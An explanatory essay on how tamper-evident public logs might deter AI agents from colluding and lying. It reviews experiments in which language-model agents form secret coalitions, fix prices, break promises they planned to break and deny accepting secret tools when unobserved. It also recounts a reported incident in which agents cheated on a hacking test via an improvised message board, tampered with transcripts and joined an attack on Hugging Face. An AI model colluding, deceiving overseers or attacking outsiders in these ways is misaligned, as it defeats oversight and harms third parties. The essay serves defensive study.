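# Shared public records as a deterrent to coordinated deception among AI agents

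## What are coordinated deception and a shared public record?

Coordinated deception occurs when two or more agents act together to make others believe something false. A shared public record is a store of many agents' claims and actions that all parties, or at least all auditors, can read and compare. Researchers have proposed such records as a defence against AI agents that lie in groups. They reason that a group has to keep its false story consistent with everything the other agents have recorded, and each extra entry might contradict it. It is less clear whether groups then lie less or just lie about things that nobody records.

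An agent here is an AI system, now usually a language model with access to tools, that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. It may read messages, run programs, place orders and hand work to other agents. People rarely watch all of this, so much of what they know about an agent's work comes from the agent's own claims. A claim is a statement by an agent, about the world or its own actions, that could be true or false. "Forty pallets arrived at 09:40" and "I counted them twice" are claims, but "Send the invoice" is not, because an instruction can't be true or false.

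AI agents already team up in ways nobody asked for. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help each other cheat on a test.

### Collusion without a lie, and a lie without collusion

Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests of those they serve or deal with. It doesn't require a false statement or even a conversation. In tacit collusion, the parties never communicate an agreement, but each watches what the others do and matches it.

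German petrol stations are the standard example of apparent collusion between pricing algorithms. In 2017 many of them began to adopt software that sets prices automatically, using data such as competitors' prices, past prices and the weather. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, reports that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two sellers, and by 9% across markets with more than one. The survey describes this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. But a petrol price is an offer, and if the stations honoured every offer, even a perfect public record of their prices would contain no contradictions.

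The reverse also happens. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, ran a simulated vending business in a test by the company Andon Labs, and it made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recounts. That is one agent lying on its own account. (The same model also proposed or joined price-coordination schemes, and then broke 11 truces, so the liars and the colluders are not two separate populations.)

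Coordinated deception is where the two overlap. Deception can be defined without requiring intention, which is awkward to attribute to software. *AI Deception* (2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines it by its effects, with the receiver of a signal forming a false belief and acting on it to the sender's benefit. An auditor can apply either definition without settling what, if anything, the agent intended. Both definitions also cover a team of agents that misleads by choosing and ordering statements that are each true, which is the attack that *Lying with Truths* (2026) sets out to build.

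### Ten agents and a warehouse

Suppose ten agents report on deliveries to a warehouse. One reads the gate camera and another the weighbridge, while the rest scan labels, count pallets, update the stock list or approve invoices. Several contractors run the agents, and the warehouse owner pays the contractors for each delivery handled. Four of the agents, called the coalition, agree to report goods that never arrived. The other six are called outsiders.

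If only one agent had invented the delivery, an owner who wanted a second confirmation would not get one. When four agents collude, the other three confirm the first one's report. Agreement between witnesses is normally good evidence, but here the coalition has fabricated it. Whether a shared record exposes the lie depends on the other six agents and on evidence the four may not control, such as the weighbridge reading.

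For the record to deter the four, five things have to go right:

1. The claim goes into the record when the agent makes it, and so do the observations that could contradict it. If the four confirm the delivery in a private message to the accounts department, the record holds nothing to compare.
2. The entry stays as the agent wrote it. An agent with permission to edit the stock list can tidy up afterwards.
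3. Somebody carries out a cross-check, meaning a comparison with another agent's claim or with independent evidence. A weighbridge reading of an empty lorry does the coalition no harm until someone puts it next to the delivery report. And if the only agents who could see that loading bay belong to the coalition, there is no honest report to compare.
4. The contradiction leads back to an author. Two entries that conflict show that at least one is false, and leave open which one, and who runs the agent that wrote it.
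5. The author loses something. A contractor who can delete the guilty agent and start a fresh copy the same afternoon has lost very little.

Any of these steps can fail. The first four determine the exposure probability, written *d*, which is the chance that someone shows a given false claim to be false and traces it to its author. To calculate *d*, multiply the probabilities of the four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, *d* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If capture, storage and tracing are still that reliable but somebody compares the entries only one time in ten, *d* drops to about 0.07, and the log deters very little deception.

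### When does a single lie stop paying?

Write *g* for what an agent (or whoever runs it) gains from one false claim, and *S* for what it loses on exposure. A lie told once does not pay if

*d* × *S* ≥ *g*.

The general form comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: people offend if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources some other way. Suppose an offence brings in *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p* and the punishment is worth *f*. Someone who cares only about the average result then expects

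*p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*.

If acting honestly brings no extra gain, the offence has no expected net gain once *pf* reaches *Y*. Replacing *p*, *f* and *Y* with *d*, *S* and *g* gives the condition above.

In this set-up the offender keeps *Y* even when caught, so *S* has to include anything the owner takes back. Suppose a phantom delivery is worth $1,000 to one contractor, and if the lie is exposed, the owner takes back the $1,000 and charges another $4,000. *S* is then $5,000, and the lie stops being profitable on average once *d* reaches 0.2.

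For people, the certainty of being caught seems to deter more than the severity of the sanction, although the formula makes doubling either appear equally effective. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI models, cites deterrence research with this finding. Becker knew of the same generalisation from judges, and showed that within the model it holds only if offenders like risk. If they dislike risk, severity matters more. Greater deterrence from certainty would favour records, which work mainly on *d*, but there is no particular reason to think a language-model agent shares human offenders' taste for risk.

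The two numbers also affect each other because checking costs money. In the model from *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), an agent is deterred once the chance of monitoring reaches the gain divided by the penalty, which is the same condition rearranged. A higher penalty lowers that threshold, but under some of the model's monitoring regimes the overseer responds by reducing monitoring to the new threshold, and infractions don't fall. For example, a warehouse owner who doubles the fine and then halves the cross-checks leaves *d* × *S* unchanged.

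The analysis so far covers a single lie. The calculation is different for a coalition that reports goods that do not exist every week, because it risks being caught each time and its old entries remain open to comparison.

### Proposals for AI agents

The idea of putting AI systems on a ledger is older than the current generation of agents. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) listed audit trails and secure identities among its conditions for safe AI.

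The version with most bearing on groups of agents is from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that very general AI capabilities appear first in a network of specialised agents that trade and delegate, before any single model has them. They would have such agents operate inside controlled markets, and several of their rules for those markets match the steps above closely:

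- Agents' transactions and decisions go into an append-only ledger, with enough detail for an overseer to trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, and the hashes link the entries together, so that a later change shows.
- Every agent has a persistent cryptographic identity that nobody can forge. The market ties it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner before the agent may enter, and the same goes for agents that other agents create.
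- Before an agent takes on high-stakes work it deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

Tomašev and colleagues cover capture, storage, tracing and loss, but say less about comparison. They write that methods for detecting collusion still "need to be developed", and suggest searching the transaction network for oddities such as circular payments, or price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. They also accept that algorithms can collude tacitly by watching market signals. Their scheme is a design, offered as one of several layers of defence, and they do not expect any single measure to be enough. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a smaller system, with a public list of rules and sanctions and an append-only log of their enforcement, and tested it on language models in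 simulated markets.

Human institutions have long fought collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five groups and looks for a counterpart to each among AI agents.

| Human measure | Example among people | Counterpart for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | A €2.93 billion EU fine on truck makers for a price cartel | Lower rewards, loss of tools, temporary or permanent exclusion |
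| Leniency and whistleblowing | Full immunity for MAN, the truck maker that revealed the cartel | Immunity for the first agent to report; bounties for agents that spot collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening of bids in public procurement | Default logs of messages, actions and memory use; overseer agents; random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Agents that act without seeing each other's current moves; a mix of different models |
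| Governance | Independent observers in procurement meetings | Separate teams for building and monitoring agents; staged roll-outs; a human-operated shutdown |

A shared record belongs in the monitoring row, and sanctions and leniency rely on it for evidence. It is harder to combine with market design, because several market design measures work by limiting what agents can see about each other.

Idowu and colleagues give some evidence that penalties can work on software. They describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms set prices. Without a penalty, the algorithms reliably learned to collude. Penalizing them for pricing above the market average reduced collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. But the learning rule applied the penalty automatically, so nobody had to find a contradiction or trace it to anyone, as a shared record requires.

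Idowu and colleagues name four difficulties that they think are new or worse with AI. Attribution is hard because coordination can emerge from training without anyone deciding on it. The warehouse ledger may show which agent wrote an entry, and still leave the owner unsure whether to blame the contractor, the model's developer or some feature of the training. Identity is changeable: a developer can alter a sanctioned model by 1%, release it under a new name and start again with a clean history. (The link to a legal owner in the DeepMind proposal is an attempt to deal with this. It works as far as owners are harder to replace than agents.)

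Telling collusion from useful cooperation is, to my reader's likely surprise, no easier with complete logs.

The warehouse owner wants the ten agents to talk to each other and agree on a count. Four agents that run on the same model may also misread a smudged label in the same way, and their entries would look just like those of four conspirators. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects the balance between allowing cooperation and preventing collusion to stay difficult, because AI companies are training agents to work in teams and will probably do so more. Agents that learn which patterns bring penalties may also avoid those patterns while continuing to collude, for instance by adding noise to their actions or taking turns.

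### Higher costs or a change of place

One hypothesis is that a shared record deters a coalition from lying together by raising *d* until the lie no longer benefits its members. The other, displacement, is that the coalition moves its misconduct from a recorded activity to one that is recorded less well or not at all.

In Becker's model, the number of offences of one kind depends partly on what a person could earn from other kinds, and Becker cites evidence that offenders switch between them. He also remarks that cash has an obvious advantage over cheques in illegal deals because it leaves no record of the transaction.

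Both hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the four agents have time for one scheme. Phantom deliveries bring in $1,000 each, and false damage reports, which let a contractor bill for repairs nobody made, bring in $600. Exposure costs $4,000 for either scheme, and *d* starts at 0.05 for both. The expected profit is then $800 for a phantom delivery and $400 for a false damage report, so the coalition invents deliveries. Now the owner introduces a shared record of arrivals, which raises *d* to 0.5 for phantom deliveries but leaves it at 0.05 for damage reports. A phantom delivery now loses $1,000 on average, so the coalition switches to false damage reports.

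The record has made phantom deliveries unprofitable, so the four now file false damage reports instead. The owner is still better off, losing $600 each time instead of $1,000. If damage reports had been worth less than $200, the four would have stopped lying altogether. If they had found an unrecorded scheme that cost the owner more than it earned them, the owner could have ended up worse off than before. A count of phantom deliveries would fall to zero in all three cases.

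## How readily do language-model agents collude?

The warehouse example assumed that four agents would agree to lie once lying benefited them. Experiments on language models support three findings that discussions of AI collusion often conflate. Agents can collude when told to. Many also collude when only given the means, such as a private chat. And in simulated markets, agents given only a profit goal can drift into high prices without communicating. A record is more useful when agents plan in messages, because there are messages to read.

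### When somebody tells them to

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of agents cooperative tasks for which the researchers can calculate the best possible result. In one task, the agents act as software engineers, each claiming a ticket from a shared list. In the others, they route patients through hospitals or schedule meetings. The agents discuss, then act, and the team earns a joint reward that divides into a share for each agent.

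Knowing the optimum lets the researchers measure collusion by regret, the reward that agents could have earned but didn't. The team's overall regret is the best possible joint reward minus the actual one. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret. For example, if two colluding agents could each have gained 1 more point and the four outsiders could each have gained 4, the coalition advantage is 3. This number depends only on what the agents did. A language model, GPT-5.4, separately reads their messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

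The team tested 19 models. Giving two agents a private channel and an instruction to maximise their combined reward raised the coalition advantage in 15 of the models, compared with runs that had only a public channel. It also raised the message score by at least one point in 15 models. Across models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero, so models whose agents talked more like conspirators did not reliably gain more.

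Nakamura and colleagues call plans that don't turn into action "collusion on paper". For example, agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, plotted over tickets but gained little, so the researchers let them choose first. They still gained little, although better tickets were available. These agents apparently lacked the skill to collude, so their failure is not very reassuring if later models coordinate better.

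A coalition's success also depended on its members' roles. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their goals, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little.

One experiment, the meeting task, involved coordinated deception in the strict sense. Several agents followed instructions to repeat the same false claim, for instance that a colleague was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The researchers then showed every agent an unalterable record of the colleague's true availability. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, but the liars kept sending about as many false messages as before. The record protected the listeners but didn't deter the liars, who had been instructed to lie and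 lost nothing by failing. The record was also ideal, since it was correct by construction and covered exactly the fact in dispute.

Reading the private channel also worked. In the ticket task, a monitor read the coalition's messages and posted any it flagged to the public board. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 across 40 paired runs.

### When somebody offers them the chance

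The same study included a version with no instruction to collude. Two randomly chosen agents got a private channel, which the prompt described in the same way as the public one. The message score rose by an average of 0.51 points across the 19 models (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The advantage was positive in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would give. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a gain over 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for the longer test because its first result looked high.

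Even the rise in the message score is hard to interpret. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is teamwork by most standards. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, and the design can't separate the effect of that opportunity from the effect of secrecy.

Competing agents used a private channel much more aggressively. A post on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Each agent aimed to maximise its profit and could send messages or stay silent. No prompt suggested coordination, but sellers from all 13 models proposed price floors, and some took turns winning. Another model, o3, rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share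 of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

I would not read much into the exact percentages, because o3 was one of the models it rated, and its ratings concern what agents wrote more than what buyers paid. The prompt also told agents that someone else was responsible for risk checks.

But the agents colluded openly. One seller wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". Anyone with access to the chat could have caught them.

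*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents will accept a means of colluding that they are free to refuse. It uses two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze each other for a few turns. An agent was offered either a secret channel to one partner or secret strategic hints for both of them. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

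When Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools as unfair, ten of the 12 models accepted both at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness in its explanation and accepted anyway. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When they described the tools as private and exclusive but not as unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

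An agent that accepts a neutrally described private channel is less blameworthy, since many private channels are harmless. But someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to describe the channel as unfair. Wording could also reduce acceptance, which fell to between 0 and 16% among the larger open-weight models and the commercial models when the offer raised ethical concerns.

Collusion also requires a partner that agrees to it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. One model that consistently refuses can therefore block many coalitions in a mixed group, at least while the others keep inviting it.

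Four small open-weight models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, the secret channel cut the colluders' rate of challenging other players from 98% to 31%. Their bluffing rose only from 44% to 51%, yet their average score tripled, from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. Nearly three quarters of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. If warehouse agents colluded in this way, by no longer checking each other, a search for extra false entries might turn up little, and a pair of agents that never query each other's counts would be the better clue.

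Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four newer models in Liar's Bar. They also asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. Some of these agents had been told that the observer could check the record of the decision, and others that the observer would see only their public report. The table gives the results for the secret channel. Each acceptance rate is based on 50 offers, and each denial rate on 15 cases.

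| Model | Accepts an offer described as unfair | Accepts a neutral offer | Denies accepting, observer can check | Denies accepting, observer can't check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This is fairly direct evidence that a checkable record makes agents' reports more honest. However, the lie was a lone agent's, and the record contained the exact answer to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting a fair channel that was open to everyone, so its denials were not specifically an attempt to hide collusion. The threat of losing 10 points had no consistent effect. Under that threat, GPT-5.6 Sol's denials to an observer who couldn't check rose to 40%, while GPT-5.5's fell to 13%.

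### When only incentives push them

The oldest of these experiments, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had two agents set prices for competing firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. After each round, the agents saw both firms' prices and the demand for their own product, but they could not send each other messages. Their prices quickly settled above the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, which economists use as the benchmark for competition. Repeating the long-run profit goal in the prompt brought profits close to those of a monopoly, while mentioning that lower prices sell more units kept profits lower. When the researchers inserted worries about price wars into an agent's earlier reasoning, it set higher prices, so such worries seem to be part of the cause.

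In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had agents run two firms and choose how much of two products each firm would make. They tested six models, and the firms could not communicate. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product, and consumers kept about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. Some specialisation was likely because each firm could make one product more cheaply, but agents also split the market when the cost difference was tiny. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later tested penalties in the same kind of market.

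More recent work confirms the drift towards collusion and shows that it depends heavily on the set-up. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) saw two Gemini agents divide a market within two rounds when given a prompt about efficiency. With a prompt about dominating the competition, the agents had only partly divided it by round five. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), average prices among GPT-4 agents were 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports high prices even for identical goods, where older pricing algorithms usually compete prices down. This happened only with some ways of deploying the agents and against some opponents.

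It is unclear whether telling agents not to collude is enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive benchmark and almost down to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reproduced Fish and colleagues' prompt effect with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the benchmark. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the benchmark, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered them further. The two studies used different models and markets, so I wouldn't rely on a warning alone.

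Like the petrol stations, these pricing agents never had to make a false claim, so a record that only exposes contradictions would miss them.

### Promises that agents plan to break

Experiments so far provide more evidence about collusion than about lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured false public statements directly in *When Agents Lie*. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent privately wrote down its plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose its real action. The researchers told the agents to maximise their outcome, but did not tell them to lie or collude. The announcements were not binding.

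The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In groups of one model, the share of announcements that agents broke varied enormously by game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (a joint project that rewards the lowest effort) | 97% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (the joint project) | 62% (one player must volunteer or all lose) |
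| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (fishing a shared lake) | 99% (a bar that is only fun when uncrowded) |

The figures 0% and 98.6% come from different models, although the paper's summary presents them as the range for a single model. Llama has the widest range of any single model, and it is still wide enough that it makes little sense to ask how honest a model is without specifying the situation.

When agents broke promises, they had usually planned to do so in private. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 had planned more than 99% of its broken promises. By my count from the paper's figures, most broken promises were planned in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game in which agents broke any. The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, with under 5% planned. The prompt may have encouraged planning, because it had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say. A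 written plan also may not reflect the process that produced the action.

A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In the restaurant game, if all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets 3 points. If all order the expensive one, each gets 2, but a lone diner who orders it while the rest order the cheap one gets 6.8. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in this game by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Counting contradictions would rank them among the worst liars, even though they were the most cooperative group in the game and earned almost 3 points each.

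After every round, each agent saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, effectively a small shared public record. Some agents became more honest. In a game about contributing to a common pool, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. But it kept breaking more than 90% in the restaurant game, and in the volunteering game the share it broke rose from 10% to 33%. The experiment had no version without the record, so it doesn't show how much of either trend came from being seen.

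In groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, about 90% of the agents announced the cheap dish in the first round of the restaurant game and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were still making this selfish order but announcing it truthfully. Their payoff stayed at 2 points throughout.

### How far do the games predict real work?

Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems, and the warning applies to the other experiments too. Payoffs are explicit in these games but vague in real jobs. Bluffing is part of the rules of Liar's Bar, and price-fixing by simulated sellers harms nobody. Prompts that tell agents to maximise a score may also produce some of the behaviour. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, but the eight open-weight models accepted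 them as often as before.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral channel when the prompt didn't mention observers, but always refused it when the prompt mentioned an external evaluator, even one that couldn't see its decision. So an obvious test could understate how often agents collude outside tests. It could also overstate this if a model treats the test as a game in which tricks are acceptable.

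I think the experiments are good evidence of what agents can do and of what changes their behaviour, but poor evidence of how often they will collude. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a product of artificial games. Although those agents were also working on a test, nobody had offered them the board as a way to cheat.

Coverage of newer models is patchy. Fish and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026 and found that their pricing results still held with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were offered the secret tools, but only the small open-weight models played whole games with those tools. When Nakamura and colleagues did not instruct models to collude, larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained little even when instructed to collude.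 None of these experiments covers the strongest models available in December 2026, which could be more reluctant to collude or better at carrying out their plans.

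## What can a tamper-evident log prove, and what can it miss?

In the experiments, the researchers kept the record and the colluding agents had no way to edit it. Outside the laboratory, someone else has to keep it, and they may be careless, hacked or part of the scheme. The standard remedy is a transparency log, an append-only record built so that anyone can prove a later change or deletion. It handles that problem very well but does almost nothing about entries that were false when they were added. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents exploited this weakness in their own records.

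### Eight entries in a tree

Transparency logs rely on hashes, the short fingerprints that link the entries in the DeepMind ledger. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

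If a log operator hashed the whole log at once and published the result, checking one entry would require downloading everything. Ralph Merkle's 1979 solution is to hash each entry, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one is left. If the warehouse log has eight entries, we can call their hashes h1 to h8 and the hash function H.

| Level | Hashes |
| --- | --- |
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
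| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

The root depends on every entry and on their order. If someone changes entry 3 from 40 pallets to 44, then h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. (Real logs also put a different prefix in front of entries and of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

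The operator then publishes a signed tree head, which contains the number of entries, the time, the root and a digital signature. The operator makes the signature with a secret key that only it should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Publishing the head commits the operator to all eight entries.

Now suppose the warehouse owner has a copy of entry 3 and the signed tree head, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which here is just three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The owner does the rest:

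1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root in the signed tree head.

If they match, the entry is in the log. To fake a match, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log with eight (2³) entries needs a proof of three hashes, and one with about a billion (2³⁰) needs 30. At 32 bytes per hash, an owner can check one claim among about a billion using 960 bytes of hashes.

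A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the owner saved the tree head when the log had six entries and its root was H(h1234, h56). The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. From these the owner calculates H(h1234, h56), which should equal the old root, and H(h1234, H(h56, h78)), which should equal the new one. If the operator has rewritten entry 3 since then, the owner would need the old value of h1234 to get the old root and the new value to get the new root, so no single set of hashes can produce both.

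Only someone who kept the old head can detect the rewriting, because a reader who arrives afterward has nothing to compare the new head with.

### One operator, two histories

Nothing described so far stops the operator from keeping two logs. Suppose the operator is colluding with the four agents that invent deliveries. It shows the owner a log in which entry 8 reports a delivery that never happened. The haulage company would know that no such lorry set out, so the operator shows it a log in which entry 8 is about something else. This is called a split view. Both readers receive valid proofs, so neither can detect it alone.

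Readers who have been shown different versions of the log can detect the split by comparing tree heads, a practice called gossip. If both heads cover eight entries, for example, the readers will have two different roots for the same log size, both signed by the operator, and can show them to any third party as evidence of cheating. The operator can't merge the two histories later, because no consistency proof connects them. To hide the split, it has to keep showing each reader the same version that reader saw first, forever.

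Gossip depends on contact between readers who have seen different versions of the log, and a dishonest operator will try to show conflicting versions to readers who don't communicate. Independent witnesses are a more dependable defence. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof, which doesn't require reading the entries, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid.

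Suppose a log has *n* witnesses, and readers accept a head only if at least *k* of them have signed it. To maintain two histories, the operator needs *k* signatures on each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but two witnesses that go offline can stop readers from accepting anything new.

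The formula assumes that each witness decides independently whether to cheat. Five witnesses run by one company, or five agents running on the same model, may offer little more protection than one. Protecting a record against colluding agents therefore requires a group of witnesses that won't collude with them or with each other.

### How the method worked for web certificates

Certificate Transparency is a long-running public test of these ideas. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can generally issue one for any site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, and someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of users in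 Iran.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, then at Google, responded with RFC 6962 (2013), a specification for public certificate logs that uses the hashes, tree heads and proofs described above. RFC 9162 revised it in 2021, but the big logs stayed with the older design and later variants of it.

Chrome began to require logging for one premium class of certificates in January 2015. That September, Google's staff found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 improper test certificates. Google found more with a few minutes' searching, so Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates. After further failures, Chrome stopped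 trusting the company's old certificates altogether in 2018, by which time Symantec had sold its certificate business.

The logs are strict enough to reveal accidental errors. In 2021, one wrong bit in a stored hash left DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log unable to match its own signed tree head, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

Detecting misconduct through a public log depends on someone checking it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public lookup service. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs logs of its own and offers customers alerts about new certificates. Yet it learned of these certificates from outsiders in September 2025.

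Certificates suit this method unusually well for two reasons. First, browsers that enforce logging reject a certificate unless it comes with a log's signed promise to include it, usually within a day, so a false certificate kept out of the logs is of little use against them. Second, a site's owner knows which certificates it asked for, so it can immediately recognize a false one in the log. The warehouse owner can copy the first condition by refusing to pay for any delivery whose report lacks a receipt from the log. The second is harder to copy, because perhaps nobody outside the loading bay knows whether forty pallets arrived.

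### An intact record of a false claim

An inclusion proof shows that an entry was in the log when the operator signed the tree head. Consistency proofs show that nobody has changed it since. If the four agents report a delivery at 09:40 that never happened, the log will preserve their lie. It may make the lie more convincing, because an auditor will find four matching reports that nobody has altered.

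The proofs also cover only what somebody submitted. If the weighbridge agent never files its reading of an empty lorry, nothing in the tree shows that the reading is missing. A signature on an entry shows only that the signer had a particular key. If the four agents share a machine, one of them might sign for all four. Linking keys to accountable owners is a separate problem.

Even perfect storage raises the exposure probability, *d*, only modestly. If every other step succeeds nine times in ten, *d* rises from about 0.66 to about 0.73. If somebody compares entries only one time in ten, it rises from about 0.07 to about 0.08. That increase would do little to deter a coalition that has been getting away with false deliveries, but perfect storage is still worth having because it takes few resources and other defences rely on it.

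### Agents that tampered with their own transcripts

The July 2026 incident is the best available evidence of which of these weaknesses agents would exploit. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198.

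The agents had improvised this board inside a shared internal service. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used it joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

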